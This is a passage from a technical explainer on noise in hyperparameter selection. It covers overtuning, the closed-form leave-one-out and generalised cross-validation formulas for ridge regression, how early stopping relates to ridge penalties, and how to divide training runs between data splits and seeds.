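Elastic Net has a convex loss, so a program that solves it fully finds essentially the same model whatever the seed, whereas training the neural network and the boosting programs usually involves random choices. This difference in training noise may explain why Elastic Net had less overtuning, but Elastic Net is also less flexible and has fewer hyperparameters, which leaves fewer ways to fit the quirks of a particular validation set.

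Schneider and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Makarova and colleagues tuned Elastic Net, XGBoost and a random forest on 19 data sets. Elastic Net's test performance often declined while its validation performance was still improving. Makarova and colleagues trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. This randomness may have contributed to the decline, but the two studies also used different data and search methods. A cleaner test would be to tune Elastic Net twice on the same splits, once with an exact solver and once with stochastic gradient descent.

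It is just as hard to isolate the effect of early stopping. Three collections had almost no overtuning, and in all three the scores came from the final epoch, so there was no contest among checkpoints:

- FCNet covers 62,208 settings of a small neural network on each of four regression data sets.
- LCBench covers 2,000 settings on each of 35 classification data sets.
- PD1 covers at least 1,300 settings on each of 18 tasks, including image classification with larger networks.

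These collections also differ from the others in their data and their learners, so the lack of checkpoint selection may not be the reason. They do show that trying very many settings need not do harm. Among 62,208 equally good settings, noise puts the best score about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, which is less than twice the lead of the best of 50. If the noise is small compared with the real differences between settings, even a lead of that size hardly affects the choice.

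In another collection, by Grinsztajn and colleagues, the stopping set was separate from the data used to compare settings, but neural networks were still prone to overtuning, especially on classification tasks.

### Overfitting without seeds, stopping or random splits

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found the same problem with models that have no training noise at all. They used kernel ridge regression, which bases its predictions on how similar a new example is to each training example:

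$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\big(-\eta\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\big) + b.$$

The hyperparameters are $\eta$, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a penalty strength $\lambda$. Once these are fixed, $\alpha$ and $b$ are the solution of a system of linear equations. If $C$ is the matrix of that system, the error on example $i$ of a model trained without it is

$$y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)} = \frac{\alpha_i}{(C^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

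A single fit therefore gives all the leave-one-out errors exactly. Every example is left out once, so there is no random division into folds. The only remaining randomness in the score comes from which examples the developer collected.

Cawley and Talbot chose the hyperparameters by minimising the sum of squared leave-one-out errors. They compared two versions of the model on 13 data sets, most of them split into training and test data in 100 different ways. The simple version has one $\eta$ for all features, and the flexible version has a separate $\eta$ for each. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal hyperparameters the flexible version could never be worse.

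The flexible version had a lower leave-one-out score on 11 of the 13 data sets, but a higher test error on eight of those 11. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training examples and 13 features, the leave-one-out score improved from 42.6 to 37.0 while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The flexible version was significantly better on only one data set.

They also used four-fold cross-validation to tune the flexible version on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each, and tracked the cross-validation error and the true error at each step. The average cross-validation error fell throughout, but the average true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, much as it does when a neural network trains for too long.

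Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important as low bias in a score used to choose settings. The score only has to be lowest at the best setting, so one that is always too optimistic by a similar amount can lead to better choices than an unbiased one that varies a lot from sample to sample.

The optimism often differs between methods. To save time, many researchers tuned on only the first five divisions of each data set and used the median of the resulting hyperparameters for the rest. Compared with tuning afresh on every division, this shortcut made kernel ridge regression look 1.0 points better on the heart data, but a rival classifier only 0.3 points better. Across the 13 data sets, kernel ridge regression with the shortcut appeared significantly better than two rivals tuned afresh. When all three were tuned afresh, there was no significant difference.

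Reusing test examples during tuning caused only some of this optimism. The shortcut also gave better results on artificial data with no reuse, because the median of five noisy choices is usually better than a single one. It therefore hid the loss in performance that noisy tuning causes for a user who tunes only once.

### Should the developer pick a lower score?

If all settings are equally noisy and their true accuracies are normally distributed, the setting with the highest score is still the best choice, even though its score is too high. This can change when some settings are noisier than others, as some learning rates were in Jordan's experiments. Suppose again that true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point. A steady setting with a noise variance of 0.5 scores two points above average, and an erratic one with a variance of 3.0 scores three points above. The expected true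 advantage is $2 \times 1/1.5 \approx 1.3$ points for the steady setting and $3 \times 1/4 \approx 0.8$ for the erratic one, so the steady setting is the better choice despite its lower score.

Ng (1997), in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation Data*, proposed deliberately choosing a model with a higher validation error than the lowest one. His method, LOOCVCV, works roughly as follows:

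1. For different values of $n$, it uses a form of leave-one-out cross-validation to estimate the true error of the model that would win a contest among $n$ candidates.
2. It finds the $n$ with the lowest estimate. Beyond this number, further candidates do more harm than good.
3. It converts this $n$ into a percentile and picks the model at that point in the full ranking. The best of 19 random candidates, for example, is on average 5% of the way down from the top.

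In Ng's experiments, this method consistently beat picking the lowest validation error, even with fairly large validation sets, but the experiments covered only one domain with noisy data. Schneider and colleagues note that the method can be too cautious when there is little noise, and sometimes does worse than picking the best score. With little noise, a model far down the ranking is likely to be truly worse. The method also requires that candidates are drawn independently, as in random search, and that the error measure is an average over examples, as with accuracy. It is therefore unsuitable for searches that learn from earlier scores and for measures such as AUC.

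Other methods use the noise more directly. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* adds a penalty for models whose errors change a lot when the training data change, and sets the size of the penalty by another round of cross-validation. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (2017) uses hypothesis tests to find the set of all settings that could plausibly be the best. When many scores are close, this set is more informative than a single winner.

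A developer could also compare the leading settings on data held out from the search, but this leaves less data for the search itself. Schneider and colleagues describe a study by Lévesque, who tuned one kind of classifier on 118 data sets and found that holding out an extra set for the final choice made the results worse for this reason.

Ending the search sooner also has mixed results. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that ends a search when the likely further improvement is smaller than the noise in the validation score. The rule reduced overtuning, but the final model was worse on test data nearly as often as it was better, because some searches ended before finding a good setting.

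## What noise disappears when the model is deterministic or has a closed-form solution?

A deterministic model has no training noise, because the same data and hyperparameter setting always give the same fitted model. It still has split noise. Some deterministic models also have a closed-form solution, a formula that gives their fitted parameters. For ridge regression, a second formula gives the exact result of leave-one-out cross-validation, so a developer can compare penalties without a seed, a stopping set or a random split.

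### Fixed seeds, determinism, formulas and stability

People call results "reproducible" because of several properties that do not always go together:

- A fixed seed makes a random procedure repeatable. The procedure still makes random choices, but they are the same every time.
- A deterministic procedure makes no random choices, so it has no seed to fix.
- A closed-form solution is a formula for the fitted parameters. The program computes them directly instead of approaching them in many small steps.
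- A stable procedure gives a similar model when the data change slightly. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, describe the opposite, model instability, as a well-known problem in statistics.

| Model | Repeatable with a fixed seed? | Free of random choices? | Formula for the parameters? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
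| Ridge regression | Yes, with any seed or none | Yes | Yes | Usually, if the penalty is large enough |
| Decision tree | Yes | Yes, with a fixed rule for ties | No | Often not |
| Ridge regression on random features | Yes | No | Yes, for a given set of features | Usually, if the features stay the same and the penalty is large enough |
| Neural network | Yes, apart from GPU effects | No | No | Often not |

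Decision trees can be deterministic and still unstable. The training algorithm picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the training examples, splits them by their answers, and repeats this within each group. Suppose the best first question leaves 10 examples on the wrong side and the second-best leaves 11. Replacing two examples can make the second question the better one. The tree then starts with that question, and the later questions are chosen for different groups of examples.

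Ridge regression on random features has a closed-form solution but is not deterministic, because the program draws random functions of the inputs before fitting a ridge regression to their values. Eve and colleagues used 50 such functions and drew new ones for every fit. Each fitted model is the exact solution for the functions drawn, but a different draw gives a different model.

Whether training is deterministic depends on the training program as well as the kind of model. Elastic Net, for example, has almost no training noise with an exact solver but has some with stochastic gradient descent.

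### A fixed seed is still one draw

Suppose the developer in the running example compares two settings on one split, with seed 0 for both. The training noise in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. If this noise favours the first setting by 1.5 points, it will do so every time the developer runs the program.

The expected risk of a hyperparameter setting is an average over seeds. A developer who uses only seed 0 estimates the setting's risk for that seed, which can differ from the average if some seeds do better than others. For a deterministic model the two are the same, and Eve and colleagues point out that retraining such a model on the same split adds no information.

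Using the same seed on many splits can do less harm. In the running example, no seed is better than another on average across splits, so $V_{\text{seed}}$ is zero and all the training noise comes from combinations of split and seed. A new split changes the training data, so a network trains differently even if it starts from the same weights. The training noise is then different on each split, and averaging over splits reduces it.

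This would not work for random features. If the program draws them before reading the data, seed 0 produces the same 50 functions on every split. An unlucky set lowers the score on every split, so $V_{\text{seed}}$ is positive and averaging over splits cannot remove it. The developer would have to change the seed along with the split.

### Where the ridge formula comes from

Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row $x_i$ per example, $y$ the list of outcomes, and $\beta$ the weights. The fitted weights minimise

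$$\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors on the training data, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only hyperparameter. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

$$-2X^\top(y - X\beta) + 2\lambda\beta = 0.$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\beta$ gives $(X^\top X + \lambda I)\beta = X^\top y$, and therefore

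$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains why this always works when $\lambda$ is positive. If two features are nearly copies of each other, $X^\top X$ has an eigenvalue close to zero, and inverting the matrix is numerically unreliable. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. A $\lambda$ as small as 0.001 can be enough to make the inversion reliable, although the best value for prediction may be much larger.

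The penalty also makes the weights depend less on the particular sample. It is possible to describe the features by perpendicular directions, each with a number $d_j^2$ that measures how much the examples spread out along it. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares fit along direction $j$ by

$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $d_j^2 = 14$ keeps 93% of its fit and one with $d_j^2 = 0.1$ keeps 9%. If only the noise in the outcomes changes, the variance of the weights is multiplied by the square of this fraction, so it falls by 13% in the first direction and by 99% in the second. The model also adds bias, because it shrinks any real signal in these directions.

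Hastie notes that the program has to find the directions only once. It can then calculate the weights for any number of penalties with little extra computation. A developer who compares 50 learning rates for a neural network has to train 50 networks, and each adds its own training noise.

### Leaving out every example with a single fit

For each example, leave-one-out cross-validation fits a model to all the other examples and measures its error on the one left out. For ridge regression, including the kernel version that Cawley and Talbot used, all $n$ errors can be computed from a single fit to all the data.

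The fitted values are $\hat y = Hy$, with $H = X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the leverage of example $i$, which is how much $\hat y_i$ goes up when $y_i$ goes up by 1. Examples with unusual features have high leverage.

Let $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$ be the prediction for example $i$ from a model fitted without it. Now imagine putting the example back, but with this prediction as its outcome. The model already predicts it perfectly, so including it adds no error and the best weights stay the same. Fitting all $n$ examples with this one changed outcome therefore predicts $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$ for example $i$. But the fit is linear in the outcomes, so changing $y_i$ to $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$ moves the fitted value by $h_{ii}$ times the change:

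$$\hat y_i^{(-i)} = \hat y_i + h_{ii}\big(\hat y_i^{(-i)} - y_i\big).$$

Subtracting both sides from $y_i$ and writing $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$ for the ordinary residual gives

$$y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)} = \frac{e_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

An example with a leverage of 0.6 pulls the fit so far towards itself that its residual is 40% of its leave-one-out error. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the same identity by calculating how removing one row changes the inverse matrix. The calculation also gives the weights without example $i$, which are $\hat\beta - (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i e_i/(1-h_{ii})$. The identity is exact for any set of features, as long as $h_{ii}$ is below 1.

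Two common steps, centring and standardising the features, change the calculation. Most models include an intercept, a constant that the penalty does not shrink. If the developer handles it by subtracting the mean from each feature, the denominator becomes $1 - h_{ii} - 1/n$, as *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) explains. Standardising rescales the features to the same spread. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) points out that doing this once on the full sample is not true cross-validation, because the left-out example helped to set the scale.

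### An example by hand

Take three examples with one feature, $x = (1, 2, 3)$ and $y = (1, 2, 2)$, and no intercept. Then $X^\top X = 1+4+9 = 14$ and $X^\top y = 1+4+6 = 11$, so the weight is $11/(14+\lambda)$ and the leverage of each example is $x_i^2/(14+\lambda)$.

Without a penalty, the weight is $11/14 \approx 0.786$. With a penalty of 1, it is $11/15 \approx 0.733$.

| Example | Residual, penalty 0 | $1-h_{ii}$ | Leave-one-out error | Residual, penalty 1 | $1-h_{ii}$ | Leave-one-out error |
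|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$, $y=1$ | 0.214 | 0.929 | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.933 | 0.286 |
| $x=2$, $y=2$ | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.733 | 0.727 |
| $x=3$, $y=2$ | −0.357 | 0.357 | −1.000 | −0.200 | 0.400 | −0.500 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowers the mean squared leave-one-out error from 0.471 to 0.287. The mean squared error on the training data rises from 0.119 to 0.132, because a penalty can never improve the fit to the training data.

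Refitting without the third example confirms the last row. The other two examples lie exactly on the line $y = x$, so an unpenalised model has a weight of 1 and predicts 3 for the third example, which is 1 too high. With a penalty of 1, the weight is 5/6 and the prediction is 2.5, which is 0.5 too high.

Trying other penalties shows that the leave-one-out error is lowest, at 0.268, when the penalty is about 1.6. Anyone who repeats the calculation with these three examples will get the same answer, but that does not make 1.6 a reliable choice, because only the third example has its lowest error at a positive penalty. For the first two, the error grows with the penalty, so it is lowest with no penalty.

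Hellton and colleagues study this kind of influence by giving one example more or less weight in the leave-one-out average. In the three-example data, the best penalty is 0 when the third example has no weight and 2.5 when it has all the weight. They call such an example a shrinker, because giving it more weight leads to a larger penalty and a simpler model. An expander has the opposite effect. They find that a single example can also greatly change the chosen penalty in real data. Plotting the best penalty against the weight of each example would let a developer spot influential examples.

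### Generalised cross-validation and the marginal likelihood

Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, proposed a way to make the choice depend less on examples with high leverage. It replaces each example's leverage with the average leverage:

$$\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}{\big(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{ii}\big)^2}.$$

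The sum of the leverages acts as a count of the model's effective parameters. In the three-example data, this sum is 1 without a penalty and 14/15 with a penalty of 1. The numerator is the training error, which is usually too low. The denominator corrects for this, with a larger correction for more flexible models.

In the hand-worked example, generalised cross-validation gives 0.268 for a penalty of 0 and 0.278 for a penalty of 1, so it favours 0, whereas leave-one-out favours 1. Generalised cross-validation is lowest at a penalty of about 0.3, and leave-one-out at 1.6. Both formulas are reasonable and neither has any random element, but they disagree about which setting is better, and three examples are too few to settle which is.

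Golub and colleagues give an extreme case in which leave-one-out cross-validation cannot be used to choose a penalty. If each feature is non-zero in only one example, leaving out that example removes all information about the feature's weight. The model then predicts zero for the left-out example whatever the penalty, so every penalty has the same leave-one-out error.

Golub and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation with 21 examples and 10 nearly redundant features. In the four runs with the least noise, the penalty chosen by generalised cross-validation gave an error at most 10% above the lowest possible with any penalty. The penalty chosen by leave-one-out gave an error at least 48,000 times the lowest. This ratio is so large partly because the lowest possible error was tiny. They stress that this is a single example, and leave-one-out often works well. *Surprises in High-Dimensional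 Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that, in the limit of large data sets, the penalty chosen by leave-one-out gives the same error as the best penalty, even when the number of features grows with the number of examples.

Another formula needs no held-out examples, even in principle. Suppose the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise in the outcomes has variance $\sigma^2$. The outcomes then have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix

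$$C = \tau^2XX^\top + \sigma^2I,$$

and the ridge penalty that matches these assumptions is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The marginal likelihood is the probability density of the observed outcomes under this model, averaged over all possible weights. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\,y^\top C^{-1}y - \tfrac12\log\det C.$$

The first term favours variances that can explain the data, and the second penalises variances that would allow for almost any data. The developer picks the variances with the highest total. The same method works for a Gaussian process, which replaces $XX^\top$ with a more general matrix of similarities between examples. The developer can then also use the marginal likelihood to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance.

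In the three-example data, the marginal likelihood is highest at a penalty of about 0.3, the same value that generalised cross-validation selects. The two methods always agree when there is only one feature and both select a positive penalty, but they usually differ when there are more features. The marginal likelihood assumes a distribution for the weights, and Golub and colleagues warn that it may select a poor penalty if the true weights do not behave like draws from that distribution. With several hyperparameters, the marginal likelihood may have more than one peak, and the peak that a search reaches can again depend on the seed if its starting points are random.

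### How early stopping resembles a penalty

A developer can also fit a linear model by gradient descent and stop early. Starting from zero weights, the program repeats

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta X^\top(y-X\beta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step uses all the examples, so there are no random batches. Along direction $j$, every step closes a share $\eta d_j^2$ of the remaining gap to the least-squares fit. After $T$ steps, a share $(1-\eta d_j^2)^T$ of the gap is left. For small steps, stopping at step $T$ therefore multiplies the least-squares fit by

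$$1-(1-\eta d_j^2)^T \approx 1-e^{-\eta T d_j^2}.$$

Like ridge regression, a short run mostly keeps the directions in which the examples spread out widely and shrinks the others. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two methods by setting

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta T}.$$

Training for twice as long corresponds to half the penalty. If the program averages the gradient over the $n$ examples instead of adding it up, the matching penalty in the ridge formula above is $n/(\eta T)$. With $u = \eta T d_j^2$, ridge regression keeps a share $u/(1+u)$ of the least-squares fit and gradient descent keeps $1-e^{-u}$:

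| $u$ | Ridge regression keeps | Stopped gradient descent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |

No single penalty reproduces a stopped run in all directions. The three-example data has only one direction, so some penalty always matches the stopped run exactly, but the rule can give a different one. With a learning rate of 0.01, 18 steps give a weight of 0.734, almost the same weight as a penalty of 1 gives. The rule gives a penalty of $1/0.18 \approx 5.6$.

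Even so, the total error of gradient descent, apart from the noise in new outcomes that no model can predict, is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching penalty. Ali and colleagues split the error along each direction into bias, from the signal that the method shrinks away, and variance, from the noise that it keeps. Gradient descent loses a share $e^{-u}$ of the signal, which is never more than the share $1/(1+u)$ that ridge regression loses, so its bias is no larger. It keeps at most 1.2985 times as much of the noise, and since variance depends on the square, its variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large.

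The bound holds at every stopping time and for any set of features. For predictions on new examples, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over true weights with random directions. On the same average, gradient descent with the best stopping time has 1 to 1.22 times the error of ridge regression with the best penalty. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the difference was 0.4%.

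### Replacing the stopping time with a formula

For a linear model, a developer can replace the stopping time with a penalty and choose the penalty by leave-one-out or generalised cross-validation. The developer can then fit the weights on all the examples, which removes the noise that a separate stopping set would add. The chosen penalty still varies from sample to sample, but not from one run to the next on the same data.

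Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, show that this also works when the data are too large for the exact ridge formula. They run gradient descent on the penalised error instead of the plain one. Without a penalty, the error on new data typically falls and then rises again. With a penalty at least as large as the best one, it falls at every step, so there is no best moment to miss. With $p$ features, the best penalty per example in their setting is

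$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ now stands for the expected sum of the squared true weights. They estimate both from the data, which takes less computing than cross-validation.

Stark and Steinberger assume that the signal is spread over many features and does not line up with the directions in which the examples vary most or least. Under this assumption, plain gradient descent never quite matches the best ridge regression, except in trivial cases. Their results can fail if the signal lies along the direction of greatest variation.

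Replacing early stopping with a penalty can make predictions worse in such cases. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor if the true relationship is linear and the data meet some technical conditions. But in some problems, ridge regression with the best penalty is worse than stopped gradient descent by a factor that grows with the sample size. This may be because ridge regression loses more of the signal in the strongest directions. In the table of shares, it still loses 9% at $u=10$, while gradient descent loses almost none. If those directions carry most of the signal, a penalty large enough to suppress the noise elsewhere removes more signal than early stopping does.

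A developer who prefers gradient descent in such a case can choose the stopping time by leave-one-out cross-validation. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that the leave-one-out error approaches the true error at every step as the numbers of examples and features grow together. In that limit, the step with the lowest leave-one-out error is as good as the best one. The paper also gives a faster way to calculate this error than repeating the run without each example.

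Generalised cross-validation works for ridge regression but not for early stopping. Patil and colleagues show that it misestimates the error at almost every stopping time, even with ideal data. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, its estimate was far from the true error, while leave-one-out stayed accurate throughout. Early stopping resembles ridge regression, but not every formula that works for one works for the other.

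Dropout and random distortion of the inputs also have counterparts in ridge regression. Hastie considers a linear regression in which dropout sets each input to zero with probability $\phi$ and divides the others by $1-\phi$. The weights that minimise the average error over all these random choices are

$$\Big(X^\top X + \frac{\phi}{1-\phi}D\Big)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of squares of each feature. In the three-example data, dropping the feature with probability 1/15 is equivalent on average to a penalty of 1. Similarly, fitting many copies of each example with small random changes to the features gives approximately a ridge regression. In both cases, the developer can replace the random procedure with its average and keep the regularisation without the noise.

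These results are for linear regression, and the correspondence is looser for other models. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result for all smooth convex losses, including that of logistic regression. At matching points, the weight vector from gradient descent is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the one from a penalty, and the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the comparison to other training methods and penalties, but describes its inequalities as "somewhat coarse". Neural networks do not have convex losses, so neither result lets a developer convert a network's stopping epoch into a penalty.

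### The running example without training noise

If the two settings in the running example belonged to a deterministic model with the same split noise, the training variance would fall from 1.0 to zero. The split variance would still be 4.0, and the two settings' split effects would still have a correlation of 0.9, so the variance of a paired difference would be $2 \times 0.1 \times 4.0 = 0.8$.

| | Early stopping | Number of epochs fixed in advance | Deterministic model |
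|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one score | 2.24 points | 2.14 points | 2.00 points |
| Standard deviation of a paired difference | 1.67 points | 1.41 points | 0.89 points |
| Independent pairs needed to detect a one-point gap | 22 | 16 | 7 |
| Chance that a setting one point better wins a pair | 73% | 76% | 87% |
| Average lead of the best of 50 equally good settings | 2.7 points | 2.25 points | 1.4 points |

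Removing training noise barely reduces the variation in single scores, because most of it comes from the split. Paired comparisons benefit much more, because pairing has already removed most of the split noise but none of the training noise. If each setting had its own data, the number of runs needed per setting would fall only from 79 to 63.

Removing training noise also makes searches more reliable. If the true accuracies of 50 settings have a standard deviation of one point, the developer loses about 0.8 points on average by choosing with noisy scores, but only about 0.35 points without training noise. The lead of 1.4 points in the table assumes that the noise in the 50 scores is independent. Neighbouring ridge penalties give very similar models, so the best of 50 penalties would usually lead by less.

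The corrected resampled t-test assumes a correlation of 0.2 between the differences from two splits. Training noise lowered the true correlation to 0.06, which made the test too strict. Without that noise, the correlation is exactly 0.2. With 22 overlapping splits, the average difference needed for significance falls from 1.8 points to 0.9, and the chance of detecting a one-point gap rises from below 10% to about 59%.

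A deterministic model needs fewer splits for the same precision, but it does not make up for a small data set. The average difference over $k$ overlapping splits has variance $0.16 + 0.64/k$, compared with $0.16 + 2.64/k$ with training noise. Six splits now give a standard error of 0.52 points, about the same as 22 splits did with training noise. With unlimited splits, the standard error is still 0.4 points in both cases.

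### The noise that remains

In LeBaron and Weigend's stock-market study, the linear model's error varied widely between data splits, but refitting the model on one split would have shown none of this variation.

Instability can cancel the advantage of a deterministic model. In the running example, paired differences have low variance because the two settings' split effects have a correlation of 0.9. Two settings of an unstable decision tree may react quite differently to the same change in the data. If the correlation were 0.5, a paired difference would have a variance of 4.0 even without training noise, and detecting a one-point gap would take 32 pairs, compared with 22 for the network with training noise.

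The leave-one-out score can also vary a lot from one sample to another. Choosing a single penalty by this score is fairly safe in large samples, but choosing many hyperparameters with little data is much riskier. In Cawley and Talbot's experiments with kernel ridge regression, a lower leave-one-out error often came with a higher test error. Changing the seed or drawing new folds would not have revealed this, because neither the fit nor the leave-one-out split was random. A developer can roughly gauge the variation by choosing the hyperparameters again on random subsamples of the data, although these overlap and are smaller than the full sample.

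A model with a steadier score can still be a worse model. A classifier that always gives the most common answer has no training noise and is barely affected by changes in the data, but it is useless. If a neural network is five points more accurate than a ridge regression on average, a standard deviation of one point between its training runs is a poor reason to prefer the ridge regression. Because of that variation, though, the developer may need more runs to compare the network's settings.

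Comparing settings on a linear model can replace network training runs only if both models respond to the choice in the same way, which is not guaranteed. For example, a linear model may need the squares and products of the raw measurements as extra features to fit a curved relationship. A network can learn such combinations from the raw measurements, so the extra features may only add noise. Other choices, such as the width of the network, do not exist in ridge regression, so the developer has to compare them on networks, where training noise affects the results.

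## How should a limited number of training runs be spent?

Suppose the developer in the running example can do only 20 training runs for each of two settings. If all the runs use one split and differ only in their seeds, the variance of the average difference is 0.8 + 2.0/20 = 0.9, and the standard error is 0.95 points. With 20 different splits of the same data and a new seed for each run, the variance is 0.16 + 2.64/20 = 0.29, and the standard error falls to 0.54 points.

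| 20 runs per setting | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 split, 20 seeds | 0.95 points |
| 5 splits, 4 seeds on each | 0.62 points |
| 10 splits, 2 seeds on each | 0.57 points |
| 20 splits, 1 seed on each | 0.54 points |

Training noise adds 0.1 to the variance in every row, because its contribution depends only on the total number of runs. The splits' contribution shrinks only when the developer adds splits. Ten splits with two seeds each are nearly as precise as 20 splits and also show how much of the variation comes from training. Four rounds of five-fold cross-validation would be slightly better than 20 random splits, at about 0.51 points, because every example is then tested equally often.

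### Measuring the benefit of more splits

Eve and colleagues measured how much precision extra splits add. Their quantity of interest is the evaluation error $\delta$, the difference between a model's score on its test part and the same model's true error on new data. On a given split, $\delta$ has a part that any fit would share and a part specific to one fit:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid \text{split}]\big)}_{A_1,\ \text{shared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\delta \mid \text{split})\big]}_{A_2,\ \text{fit-specific}}.$$

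If the test part of a split contains many ambiguous examples, every model trained on that split will score too low, whatever its seed. Each model also gets some examples wrong that another fit would get right. Averaging $K$ seeds on one split leaves $A_1 + A_2/K$, so the shared part, $A_1$, does not shrink as $K$ grows.

To express the benefit of splitting in familiar units, they define the sample gain. Let $V_K(m)$ be the variance of the average evaluation error over $K$ splits with $m$ test examples each. The gain of $K$ splits with test parts of size $n_{te}$ is

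$$G_K = \frac{1}{n_{te}}\min\{m \ge n_{te} : V_1(m) \le V_K(n_{te})\}.$$

A gain of 5 means that a developer with one split would need a test set five times as large to get the same precision.

To measure this, they simulated a regression task in which they could draw as much data as they liked. They ran the experiment 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 training and 250 test examples, and used 100,000 further examples to estimate the true error of every fitted model. The last row of the table gives the gain that Nadeau and Bengio's approximation for overlapping splits implies.

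| Model | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Nadeau and Bengio's approximation | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Ridge regression follows the approximation almost exactly. Its fits barely differ from one split to the next, so repeated splitting can at most use all 1,250 examples for testing, which is a gain of 5. With random features, the score after 200 splits is as precise as a single score on about 3,700 test examples, three times as many as the data set contains. This is because each example has been used to test about 40 different models by then, and their individual errors average out.

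In the simulation described earlier, with 100 training examples, the small network gained much more from 20 splits than from 20 seeds on one split. For random features, the gain was 9.3 with 20 splits and 2.3 with 20 seeds. Ridge regression gained nothing from 20 seeds, because the fits were identical, but its gain with 20 splits was 3.9. Repeated training helped some models a little and others not at all because the fit-specific part of the evaluation noise was 65% for random features, 55% for the network, 1% for the trees and zero for ridge regression. Compared with repeated training on one split, new splits reduced the standard deviation of the average evaluation error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for all four models.

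### Image and text models

Eve and colleagues also fine-tuned four image networks to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, and three language models to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Each split used 60% of the examples for fitting, 20% for choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and 20% for testing, so the gains apply to procedures that include early stopping. Using 20 splits gave gains of 7.6 to 11.1 with 400 images for fitting and validation, and 6.1 to 11.1 with 1,000 reviews.

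These figures are less certain than the simulated ones because they come from only 50 replications. The interval for the highest gain on images runs from 7.9 to 16.7. A check on the simulated data suggested that such intervals contain the right value about 90% of the time, not the intended 95%.

More splits also helped to rank models. At the same training size, the image network MobileNetV2 was on average 0.34 points more accurate than DenseNet121. It ranked first in 46% of replications when judged on a single split, and in 70% when judged on the average over 20 splits. With 3,000 reviews, BERT was slightly more accurate on average than XLM-RoBERTa, and it ranked first in 24% of single splits and 56% of 20-split averages. However, a significance test on the splits of one replication detected such differences far less often than the models were ranked correctly, and adding splits did not help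 the test.

Using several splits still helps when hyperparameters are tuned inside each one. In one experiment, the program compared 12 candidate settings by three-fold cross-validation on the training part of every split, then refitted the model with the best one. For the small network, the gain after 20 splits rose from 6.8 with fixed hyperparameters to 14.2 with a grid search. For the trees, it fell from 4.3 to 3.8, and the grid search picked nearly the same setting every time. Random search on the network gave 31.5, but this figure is unreliable because a few very poor fits fell on the splits used as the single-split baseline. A more stable calculation gives 16.1.

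### A larger gain does not mean less noise

The sample gain compares a model's score with its own single-split noise. Suppose model A's evaluation error has a standard deviation of 3 points on a single split and model B's has 1 point, and their gains are 15 and 5. After splitting, A still has the larger error, $3/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.77$ points against $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ for B.

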